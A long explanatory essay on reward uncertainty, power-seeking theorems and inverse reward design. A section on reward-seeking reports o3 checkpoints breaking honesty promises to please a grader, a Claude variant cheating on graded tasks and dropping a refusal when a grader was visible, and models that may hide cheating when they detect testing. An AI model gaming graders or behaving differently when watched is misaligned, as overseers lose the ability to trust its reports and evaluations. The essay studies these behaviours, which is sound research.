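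The assumption that people have preferences to write down is more contentious. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can compare them. If so, people have no true utility function, and an agent is wrong to assume that they do, even if it is uncertain what that function is. The same applies to a designer guessing at their own reward function. The engineer could think for years about clean floors and undisturbed papers without the 80% ever moving to 0 or 100. This objection does not apply to forecasts and task spreads, because code and task lists exist regardless of what people value.

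Marklund and colleagues use the designer's distribution to define performance:

performance = expected return of the agent's policy under the true reward.

The expectation averages over the true reward, the environment and the policy. The policy is random because it will depend on thinking the designer hasn't done yet. The definition therefore assesses a way of making agents rather than one finished agent. Suppose the engineer put the odds between two reward functions at 80:20 before writing any code. Coding the more likely one immediately has an expected value of 7.2, while taking a week to settle the question first has an expected value of 16.2.

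### Judging an agent by its own prior

In an appendix, Marklund and colleagues conclude that an agent's policy should be evaluated using the beliefs of the designer or a third party. They therefore don't treat the prior as the agent's belief, although doing so is common, for example in work on assistance games. If a designer chooses a distribution and builds it into an agent, the distribution is part of the algorithm that produces the agent's policy, so evaluating the policy with that distribution tests the agent against a part of itself.

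The flat example supports them. Suppose the engineer compares three robots with different built-in probabilities that the study is worth −4:

| Built-in probability of −4 | Where the robot goes | Expected value by its own prior | Expected value by the engineer's 80:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Study | 18 | 7.2 |
| 5% | Study | 15.3 | 7.2 |
| 20% | Kitchen | 9 | 9 |

The most overconfident robot looks best and the most careful one looks worst when each is judged by its own prior. The careful robot ranks first when they are all judged by the engineer's distribution. Each robot also does as well as possible under its own prior, so judging it by that prior can never reveal a mistake.

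Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a harsher example, in which a programmer makes a sign error. The robot values an action at 2 + 52θ, but the person gets 2 − 52θ. If θ is 1, the robot values the action at 54 and the person gets −50. The error is in the reward formula, but Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, likewise judge robots by the true reward. They find that a robot whose model leaves out things the person cares about can do worse than one that simply follows orders.

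How much reward an agent loses by using a wrong prior depends on the problem. Simchowitz, Schapire and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study an agent that repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. They prove that using the wrong prior reduces this agent's total reward by at most about εH², ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps and ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to any event.

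That is reassuring for a short task and a nearly correct prior, but *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) describes a case in which the loss per choice does not shrink, however many choices the agent makes. Each safe option yields a point with probability 1/2, and each risky option with probability 3/4 if it is good or 1/4 if it is bad. An agent that will make T choices has a prior that gives each risky option only a 1/T² chance of being good. The agent will almost certainly never try a risky option, so it never learns whether any of them is good. If one is, the agent loses about a quarter of a point per choice, even though it chose correctly given its prior.

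An agent that is going to learn what its designer wants still needs a prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot in their assistance game can act optimally knowing only the current state and its current belief about θ. That belief also matters to the person, who may choose an action partly for what it will teach the robot.

Their game does use the robot's prior to judge the result, which is what Marklund and colleagues object to. This is consistent because the game also assumes that the person's θ is drawn at random from that prior. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar assumption only "for now". It later considers a designer who knows from market research how much customers differ, and who must decide how uncertain to make a robot that gets a noisy signal of its customer's wishes. Customers get the most value on average when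 the robot's uncertainty matches that of a correct Bayesian update. A robot with too little uncertainty is hard to correct, and one with too much is ineffective.

Here the designer's distribution is used to evaluate the robot's, as Marklund and colleagues recommend. But it also shows that the robot's prior should be the designer's honest beliefs. The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than it seems, because an agent needs a prior to act and whoever checks the agent needs one too.

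Statisticians make a similar distinction. *Bayesian design and analysis of external pilot trials for complex interventions* separates a design prior, for judging how well a planned trial will perform, from an analysis prior, for interpreting the data, partly because regulators are unlikely to accept a sponsor's own beliefs in the analysis. *On a generalizable approach for sample size determination in Bayesian t tests* reports the objection that this split is artificial when both priors express the same informed belief. That is true of the robot with the built-in 20%, because its prior and the engineer's give the same value. But if the engineer thinks further and moves to 95:5, cleaning the study becomes the better choice, and the robot will keep cleaning the kitchen until someone updates it.

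The cases also differ in what the designer can tell the robot. The person in an assistance game knows θ. The off-switch paper assumes only that people can choose roughly in line with their utility function, though they cannot write it down correctly. The engineer may be unable to choose even that well. Asking the owner was worth up to 7.2 points in the original flat example because the owner knew the answer. An engineer who can only repeat "80:20" gives the robot nothing to learn from, and the robot would do better to give them time to think.

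### Proxy failure and other motives

Proxy failure directly motivates both the distributions that describe an agent's belief and those that describe a designer's uncertainty. The paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning opens with Norbert Wiener's warning about giving machines the wrong purpose, then describes a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt and so keeps dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Marklund and colleagues ask when misspecified objectives lead to catastrophe, and they need a distribution over true rewards to work out how bad a wrong objective is on average.

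In their March 2026 paper on catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues modelled the true reward as random because the agent does not know it. In their later paper on catastrophic performance, the randomness represents the designer's uncertainty instead. This makes little difference to the mathematics of the earlier paper, because the agent there maximises the proxy without using the reward distribution.

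Papers use distributions over tasks for different reasons. Ollivier's setting has no proxy problem, because it assumes that whoever sets a task specifies its reward fully. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the difficulty of writing rewards, and uses a uniform distribution over future goals to discourage an agent from breaking things it may need later. Its probabilities still describe which tasks may come later, not what the present reward should have been.

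Turner and colleagues give other reasons for using a distribution over reward functions. An analyst may know the environment but not the exact shaping bonuses that developers will add, or the form of the agent's intrinsic motivation, such as a bonus for exploring. The analyst may also be considering future agents whose details nobody knows yet. An analyst could have any of these doubts even if the agent's reward function were exactly what its designer wanted. Turner and colleagues also use the distribution in a way that is closer to a spread of tasks. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and the distribution sets that range.

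They add, correctly, that their results "do not hinge on such uncertainty", because the theorems also cover the case in which one reward function has probability 1. The theorems on power-seeking take a reward function, or a distribution over reward functions, and count how many ways of swapping rewards between states favour one action over another. This count needs no probabilities, but forecasting a real system's behaviour requires deciding how likely each swapped version is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be likelier than others, since designers usually try to write a good reward function. They also warn that it may be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

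## Assumptions behind a distribution over reward functions

Using a distribution over reward functions requires assumptions about what form a goal takes, which goals are possible, how likely each one is, how to compare their sizes, and what an agent does with its goal. For example, Turner and colleagues swap rewards between states, which makes sense only if a goal is a list of rewards with one entry per state. An assumption that is harmless for one purpose can determine the answer when the distribution is used for another.

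### Preferences as rewards on states

In the flat, the reward function represents the owner's whole preference with three numbers, one per room. Researchers call such a reward function Markov because the reward depends only on the present state (or the present state and action), not on what happened before.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies which tasks a designer can convey with a Markov reward function. It defines a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. Under the first definition, a reward function expresses a task if every acceptable policy has a higher value than every other policy. For each definition, the paper proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward function expresses.

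Their simplest example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, and it carries over to the flat. Suppose the owner wants the robot to do rounds, either clockwise (hall, kitchen, study, hall) or anticlockwise, but never to reverse, because that trips people up. If both rounds are optimal, the two exits from each room must be equally good. But then shuttling between the hall and the kitchen is also optimal, since it uses only those exits. If one round is slightly better than the other, changing the exit the robot takes from some single room would improve the worse round. The improved route can't be the better round, which differs in all three rooms. So no reward function makes both rounds better than every other route.

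The usual fix is to add the robot's last move to the state, so that a reward function can penalise reversing. Preferences about longer stretches of the past require the state to record more history, which quickly increases the number of states. Abel and colleagues leave out rewards that depend on the whole history partly for this reason.

They also tested how common the problem is. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists, and they ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real preferences aren't random sets of policies, so the exact shares mean little, but the failures clearly aren't confined to contrived cases. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of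 two environments without any single reward function expressing it in both, which matters to designers who don't know which environment their agent will end up in.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three classes of preference that often don't fit a Markovian reward: multi-objective, risk-sensitive, and "modal" preferences, which concern what could happen. An owner who wants the robot always to be able to return to its charger has a modal preference, because the owner cares whether the robot could return, even if it never does.

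A probability distribution doesn't solve any of these problems. If no Markov reward function expresses the owner's preference, a distribution over such functions doesn't express it either, and their average is also a Markov reward function.

### When the true reward is not a candidate

Even a preference that a reward function can express may be missing from the distribution's support. A small support is attractive because the agent needs little evidence to tell a few candidates apart. But Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by how well that candidate predicted the evidence, so a candidate that starts at zero stays there. An agent that gives the true reward function zero probability can therefore never learn it, though it can still become very confident in a wrong one.

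Suppose the robot considers only the two original candidate rewards for the study, 2 with probability 80% and −4 with probability 20%. The study's true reward is 0.5, less than the kitchen's 1. The robot repeatedly asks whether the owner would prefer it to spend a step in the study or the kitchen, and the owner answers according to the logistic rule from reward learning.

| Reward of the study | Chance that the owner picks the study |
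|---|---|
| 2 (candidate) | 73% |
| −4 (candidate) | 0.7% |
| 0.5 (true, but not a candidate) | 38% |

Suppose the owner picks the study in four answers out of ten and the kitchen in the other six. Each study answer is about 109 times likelier if the study is worth 2 than if it is worth −4, while each kitchen answer is only 3.7 times likelier if the study is worth −4. Together, the ten answers favour 2 by about 56,000 to 1, and the robot becomes more than 99.999% sure that the study is worth 2. It therefore goes to the study, which is truly worth 4.5 over the whole run, instead of the kitchen, which is worth 9.

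More questions would make the robot more confident. In general, the posterior concentrates on the candidate whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the real pattern of answers, however bad those predictions are, because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another. A statistician might notice that an owner who valued the study at 2 would pick it four times or fewer in only about 3% of such trials, but a robot that only updates doesn't make this check. It also stops expecting questions to be useful, because the value of a question depends on how unsure the robot is.

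A wider support would fix this example. If the robot's prior had covered every value between −5 and 5, its estimate would have settled near 0.5, though it would have needed more answers. A wider support does not help when the states leave out features, as they did for some of Milli and colleagues' robots, or when the robot has the wrong model of how people choose. An owner who says "kitchen" out of politeness can mislead the robot even when the true reward is among its candidates.

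### Treating all states alike

After choosing the candidate reward functions, an analyst has to decide how likely each one is. An analyst who knows nothing about an agent's goals might draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. If that distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues call the result the maximum-entropy distribution, which spreads probability as evenly as possible over all lists of rewards in that range. This makes calculations easy. With three rooms, for instance, each has a one-in-three chance of having the highest reward, and the highest reward is 3/4 on average.

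Independence is a strong claim for someone who professes ignorance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, does without it. Tarsney's agents have a utility function, which gives each final outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the distribution over these functions has to meet three conditions:

- *Symmetric*: every assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it, so (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) is as likely as (0.1, 0.9, 0.2).
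- *Regular*: every region of possible assignments with non-zero volume has non-zero probability. Nothing substantial is ruled out in advance.
- *Almost surely non-uniform*: the chance that all outcomes have the same utility is zero, because a system that doesn't care what happens hardly counts as an agent.

The maximum-entropy distribution meets all three. Setting each utility to 0 or 1 by an independent coin flip meets only the first, since it never produces values in between, and with three outcomes it makes all the utilities equal a quarter of the time. A distribution can also meet all three without making the utilities independent. For example, some agents might like nearly every outcome while others like almost none. Learning that an agent likes one outcome then makes it more likely that it likes another.

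The weaker conditions support conclusions that hold for many distributions, but Tarsney notes that calculating how much more likely one choice is than another generally requires a precise distribution. The weaker conditions also leave some comparisons unresolved, because easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents want different kinds of power.

Even if we drop independence, a deeper difficulty remains, because symmetry depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. With two outcomes, A and B, symmetry implies that A is best with probability 1/2 (ignoring ties). If B is the robot spending the night in the study, a more careful modeller might also record whether the desk lamp is on or off, which splits B into B₁ and B₂.

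| Description of the outcomes | Chance that A is best |
|---|---|
| A and B | 50% |
| A, B₁ and B₂ with independent rewards | 33% |
| The same, with normally distributed rewards and a correlation of 0.9 between B₁ and B₂ | 45% |
| A, B₁ and B₂, where B₁ and B₂ always have the same reward | 50% |

The agent and the study are the same in the first two rows. With 99 versions of B, A would be best only 1% of the time. Any distribution that treats A, B₁ and B₂ symmetrically and rules out ties gives one third, whether or not the rewards are independent. Tying the two B rewards restores the original answer by breaking the symmetry, but an exact tie also violates regularity. So the analyst has to decide which differences an agent is likely to care about, and can't base that decision on ignorance.

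The lamp affects measures of power in the same way. POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure, is a rescaled average of the best value an agent can get from a given state. Under the maximum-entropy distribution, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one uniform draw. If the robot can stay in the dead end or move to a second state and stay there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If the robot can switch a lamp on and off, recording in the state whether the lamp is on would be enough to raise the dead end's POWER from 1/2 to 2/3.

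### Unrolling the state graph

We fixed the example of the robot that had to go round in one direction by adding more of its past to the state. In the limit, each state is a complete history. The state graph, which used to loop back whenever the robot returned to a room, becomes a tree in which the robot never visits the same state twice. This is still a valid MDP of the same flat, and it can represent more preferences than the original. But the change can completely alter the predictions we get from a symmetric distribution over reward functions.

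Suppose a robot with a discount factor close to 1 first chooses whether to switch itself off permanently or stay on and be able to move freely among three rooms. An analyst gives each state an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

| What counts as a state | Chance that switching off is best |
|---|---|
| Off, hall, kitchen or study | About 1/4 |
| The full history of commands and positions | 1/2 |
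| The full history of positions only | Close to 0 |

In the first row, the robot switches off only if "off" has the highest reward of the four. In the second, the robot can still choose one of three commands at each step after it is off, although they do nothing. Each useless command still creates a new history with its own reward, so both options lead to trees of the same shape, and neither has an advantage. In the third row, the useless commands are not recorded in the history. Switching off then leads to a single sequence of histories with an average reward of 1/2 per step, while staying on lets the robot choose among three new histories at every step. Just taking the highest of the three rewards each time gives an average of 3/4.

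The second row is a reason to doubt that power-seeking is typical. The definition of an MDP allows histories as states, and in the resulting tree staying on has no advantage. The natural reply is that this result depends on very odd goals. A typical reward function on the tree might assign a high reward to being in the kitchen after one sequence of moves and a very low reward to being in the same kitchen after another. Designers rarely write such functions. If all histories that end in the same place have the same reward, the answer returns to about 1/4.

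The reply is persuasive about the goals people write down, but accepting it means granting the main point, that the state graph alone doesn't determine which behaviour is typical. The case for the first row depends on a belief about what agents care about. A forecaster could support that belief by studying real reward functions or trained systems, but not by appealing to symmetry.

### The size of a reward

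Doubling every reward in a reward function does not change the optimal policy, so the scale of a single reward function is arbitrary. But in an average over several reward functions, doubling the rewards of one function has the same effect as doubling its weight.

In the flat, rescaling one candidate can change the robot's decision. With the candidates (0, 1, 2) at 80% and (0, 1, −4) at 20%, the average reward is 1 for the kitchen and 0.8 for the study, so the robot goes to the kitchen. Dividing the second candidate by ten, to (0, 0.1, −0.4), doesn't change the behaviour that is optimal under it. But the averages are now 0.82 for the kitchen and 1.52 for the study, so the robot goes to the study. Shrinking the second candidate by more than a fifth changes the decision.

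Putting all candidates on the same scale does not fix this, because it shrinks the reward differences in the candidate where they are largest. Suppose each candidate gives the worst policy 0 and the best 1, as in the simulations by Karwowski and colleagues. For a robot starting in the hall, the kitchen then scores 0.5 under the first candidate and 1 under the second, for a weighted average of 0.6. The study scores 1 and 0, for a weighted average of 0.8, so normalising also sends the robot to the study.

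The original numbers were comparable because, in both candidates, a step in the kitchen was worth exactly one more than a step in the hall. The engineer was unsure only about the study. A designer can often find a comparison like this that they are sure about, and express the rest relative to it. This is much harder for an analyst thinking about unrelated agents, who may have no goal in common to set the scale. Scale doesn't matter for forecasts that depend only on which action each goal favours, since multiplying a goal by ten doesn't change the action. Tarsney can therefore confine utilities to the range from 0 to 1 without affecting any single agent's choices. But rescaling a goal can change averages of value, such as POWER or a designer's expected performance.

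Like adding a constant to every reward, potential-based shaping leaves the best policy alone. Someone picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to the reward for each move. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 5 for the study and 0 elsewhere pays the robot 4.5 for entering the study. Every further step there then costs 0.5, and leaving costs 5. A robot that enters and stays for good collects 4.5 and pays back a discounted total of exactly 4.5. Over any endless run the terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so every policy from that start gains or loses the same amount. Abel and colleagues trace the method to Ng's team, who in 1999 asked which bonuses leave the optimal policy unchanged.

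Because the shift is the same for every policy, shaping does not change how policies rank by average value if the robot's starting point is fixed. But it can change how starting points rank. The potential above lowers the value of starting in the study by 5 and leaves the value of starting in the hall unchanged, so it can reverse their order in average optimal value, which is the best achievable value averaged over the reward distribution.

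These free choices limit what anyone can learn from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what someone does, usually recovers only a class of equivalent functions. For example, a person who behaves optimally and always heads for the study could have the rewards (0, 1, 2) or (0, 1, 200). Observing that behaviour can't show which rewards the person has, even though the two would affect an average over reward functions very differently.

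People's mistakes can reveal the scale of their reward function, but only if the modeller has already assumed how noisy their choices are. Suppose someone picks the study over the kitchen 73% of the time. Under the logistic rule with a noise parameter of 1, that person values the study one point more than the kitchen. If the noise parameter is 2, the same choices imply a difference of two points.

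### Agents that maximise something else

To forecast an agent's behavior, the analyst also draws a reward function from the distribution, works out the best policy for it, and predicts that the agent will follow that policy. This prediction is reasonable for a program that plans directly with a coded reward, like the literal robot in the flat, but less clearly right for a neural network shaped by rewards during training.

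In 2022 Alexander Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems with colleagues, objected to the common picture of such networks as seeking reward. Training uses reward to strengthen the computations that preceded it, and the resulting network need not seek reward or even have a concept of it. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

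The objection applies to forecasts that treat the training reward as the agent's goal. It need not apply to the theorems themselves if we interpret the random reward function as whatever the agent has come to pursue. But then the distribution has to describe the goals that training produces, and knowing how designers write rewards is not enough to specify it.

Whether trained models seek reward is partly an empirical question, and it is hard to test because a model that seeks approval acts like one that follows its developers' wishes whenever the two goals agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing a model's beliefs. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's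 leadership prefers honesty. They train a second copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped. Any difference in the copies' behavior shows whose preferences the model follows.

Giving the two parties opposite wishes was essential because in early trials, when the documents described only one party, models tended to treat the others as wanting the same thing. The researchers also checked the method on three models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. In a test on short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

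They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They tested whether a model would break an explicit promise of honesty to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

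The odds of breaking the promise differ by a factor of about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. Across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the later versions also sided more with the grader. When the conflict was between other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed little. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks earns reward. The evidence comes mainly from one run, on coding tasks, and does not show how the models would act after safety training or that they value reward for its own sake. A model might please its grader to protect some other goal.

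Several recent works try to explain how training could produce this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a simpler rule from population genetics, in which a behaviour spreads according to how common it is at the start and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. For example, if a behaviour appears in 1% of attempts at first and its odds grow by 5% with each batch of training, it will appear in half of attempts after about 94 batches, but training cannot strengthen a behaviour that never appears.

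Training can reinforce a behaviour that doesn't earn reward itself. In a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that played no part in the reward function spread when it tended to accompany high-scoring actions and declined when it tended to accompany low-scoring ones. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also emphasises the starting point, describing dynamics in which early advantages grow. Two agents trained on the same reward could therefore end up with different goals.

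Variety in training may favour reward-seeking in particular. A trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in every environment. Apollo Research's framework predicts that more varied training favours such general strategies, given the same amount of compute. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at first. As a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out, the argument works only if what a model learns in one environment carries over to others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training could favour in this way, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

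An experiment at Anthropic suggests that the motive may also be present in some settings and absent in others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most easily cheated tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version and refused to help with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

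TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%. These low rates don't rule out that the models seek approval, because a model that seeks approval has good reason not to cheat when it can tell that it is being tested for cheating.

A reward-seeking model is awkward for a forecaster because of the choice of states. Its goal depends on a grader's verdict, which a reward function over hall, kitchen and study can't represent. The forecaster would have to add the grader to the states, along with the model's beliefs about what the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues point out that where there is no grader, the approval that such a model was pursuing is undefined.

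## Inferring the true reward from a proxy reward

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives a robot a way to work out which true rewards its designer might have had in mind when writing a proxy. It rests on the assumption that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour, as judged by the true reward, in the environment where they train and test the robot. A proxy is then strong evidence about situations that came up in training and almost no evidence about any others. (Marklund and colleagues assume something different in their work on catastrophe, where the proxy is independent of the environment, given the true reward.)

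The precursor of this method is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell set out the original, non-Bayesian problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they proposed choosing a single reward function under which the expert's return exceeds that of every alternative policy by a margin. Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 Bayesian version instead starts with a prior over reward functions and uses demonstrations to update it to a posterior. Researchers still use this approach, for example in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which applies it to groups whose members may care about one another's rewards. Inverse reward design uses a reward function that someone has written as evidence, instead of demonstrations.

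### The calculation

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' running example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, which the robot later encounters.

A small version with invented numbers shows how the inference works. On Alice's training map, the robot can reach the target in two steps across grass or four steps on dirt. Every step costs 1. The robot doesn't know whether Alice minds it walking on grass, so it considers two candidates:

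| Candidate true reward | Return of the grass route | Return of the dirt route |
|---|---|---|
| Grass costs nothing extra | −2 | −4 |
| Grass costs 3 extra per step | −8 | −4 |

Alice writes a proxy with the extra cost for grass, and it sends the robot along the dirt. Inverse reward design models her choice as

P(proxy | true reward) = exp(β × expected true return of the proxy's behaviour in training) / Z(true reward).

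The number β expresses how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be. At β = 0 she picks proxies at random, and at a high β she almost always picks one of the best. The normalising constant Z adds up the same exponential for every proxy she could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Bayes' rule then gives

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward).

Suppose that β is 1 and that half of the proxies Alice could have written lead the robot across the grass and half lead it along the dirt. If the true reward gives an extra penalty for grass, the chance that she writes a dirt-route proxy is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸), or 98%. If grass is harmless, the chance is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻²), or 12%. A robot that started at 50:50 and sees a dirt-route proxy therefore assigns an 89% probability to the extra penalty.

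The dirt route is worth −4 under both candidates, so the numerator alone would leave the robot at 50:50. All the evidence comes from Z, which depends on what Alice could have written instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with ordinary conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

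The robot may also encounter lava, and it considers three possibilities, that a step on lava adds −5, 0 or +5 to the reward. Alice's proxy has no entry for lava, which amounts to choosing 0. But the training map has no lava on it, so changing the lava reward changes neither the numerator nor Z. Each possibility therefore keeps its prior probability of one third, and the posterior stays wide for lava even though it has narrowed for grass.

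Z is easy to compute by hand with two routes, but in most problems the set of possible proxies is huge or infinite, and each term in the sum requires working out how the robot would behave under a different proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z in two ways. One adds up the terms for a random sample of proxies. The other compares the robot's behaviour with all possible trajectories instead of all possible proxies, which turns the problem back into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what it would do in training under the proxy, treats this behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and infers her rewards from those demonstrations. In the grass example with β = 1, this gives the same 89%.

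### From a wide posterior to caution

Suppose that on its new map the robot can take either two steps across lava or a six-step detour on dirt. The three possibilities for lava average out to no extra penalty, so a robot that maximises its average return crosses the lava, for an average return of −2 instead of −6. Hadfield-Menell said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that planning with the average reward in effect sets unfamiliar terrain to its prior value.

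The 2017 paper therefore adds a cautious planner. It draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and picks the trajectory whose lowest reward under any of them is highest. The lava route is worth −12 at worst, so the robot takes the detour. In the paper's main experiments, the planner chose the worst reward function separately at each step. This worked better than choosing one for the whole trajectory, probably because the sample then needs only one function that penalises lava, not one that is pessimistic about every terrain at once.

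Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point. Suppose action A is 10 points better than action B under one candidate and 1 point worse under another. If B counts as 0 under both candidates, A's worst case is −1 and the planner picks B. If A counts as 0, B's worst case is −10 and the planner picks A. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first cautious planner "totally failed" because of arbitrary constants like these. The solution is to choose something that must have the same value under every candidate, and this choice determines what the robot does when it is unsure. If the designer chooses the starting position, an unsure robot tends to stay where it is. Choosing the average training experience worked best in the paper's tests, and it makes an unsure robot try to repeat what it did in training.

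Those tests took place in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured how often the robot touched lava in four versions of the task.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. Another version modelled reward hacking with two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that followed its proxy literally could mistake lava for the target if the proxy relied on the first sensor. Inverse reward design gave equal probability to reward functions that relied on either sensor, so the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

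The two harder versions had no lava indicator. The robot saw 50 numbers for each square, with a distribution that depended on the terrain. The simulated designer's intended rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One version fitted these rewards to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. The other first used a classifier to label each square as one of the three.

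The cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one, even without a lava indicator. All methods did much worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target before the robot could evaluate it.

These results show that the robot can identify which parts of its reward function were never tested in training. No people took part, and in the two easier versions the researchers drew the proxies at random, so the results don't show that people design rewards in the way the method assumes. The researchers compared their method only with literal optimisation of the proxy, and a robot that avoided every unfamiliar kind of square would probably have done well too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their planner would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava.

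### More environments and better questions

Alice could resolve the uncertainty about lava by writing a second proxy for a map with lava. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), designers write a separate proxy for each environment, and the method multiplies the resulting probabilities. If Alice's second proxy sends the robot on the six-step detour, the probability that lava is harmful rises from one third to about 99%, assuming she chose among the same three lava values.

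Ratner and colleagues tested this on people. Thirty online participants tuned rewards for five grid maps, and another 60 did so for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Each participant designed rewards both separately for each environment and jointly for all of them. Designing separately took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. To check whether the gain came only from the Bayesian inference, the researchers also applied it to the jointly designed rewards. On the grid maps, this reduced their regret, but separate design was still better. The reduction is some evidence that the inference helps with proxies written by people.

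The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains, and largely disappeared when each contained two or all five. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. The participants also had an easier job than most designers, because the researchers showed them the trajectory they were supposed to produce.

Even a good proxy reveals little about how the designer ranks options other than the best one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, her best option is a non-stop flight for $7, and a proxy that penalises only price and stops already selects it. That proxy does not show that she dislikes overnight flights. The assistant therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions,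 one that would book an overnight flight for $6 and one that would book a daytime flight for $8. When she picks the second, it learns that she prefers not to fly overnight.

The assistant picks the questions it expects to be most informative. In simulations, after as few as five small questions, even randomly chosen ones, it did better in new environments than a robot using the original method. Choosing informative questions improved its performance further. But the designers were simulated, and Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that no question about behaviour in the training environment can reveal the reward of a feature absent from that environment.

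One remedy is to let the robot choose the environment as well. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), a simulated car proposes traffic situations in which a revised proxy would be most informative. One was a rather empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash. When fourteen robotics experts designed rewards with this help, the resulting cars broke fewer of seven driving rules than when the experts worked on random or difficult-looking situations. If a designer adds a feature later, the method reinterprets all the earlier proxies with that feature included. It still needs a source of realistic environments, and the robot can't query the designer about lava if none of those environments contain it.

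*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes a method in which a robot collects environments during deployment and asks about them in batches. The robot plans cautiously to limit damage until it gets answers. In simulated grids, it adapted quickly to features that first appeared in later batches.

### When the designer doesn't fit the model

A careless designer makes the robot overconfident. In the grass example, the robot's confidence that grass carries an extra penalty is 57% at β = 0.1, 89% at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 3. If Alice picked her proxy at random, that confidence should be 50%. This is a concern because *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites earlier evidence that reinforcement learning practitioners struggle to design rewards even for a small test problem. Setting β low protects against careless choices but wastes information in careful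 ones. It also doesn't correct for consistent errors in one direction, a problem Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left to future work.

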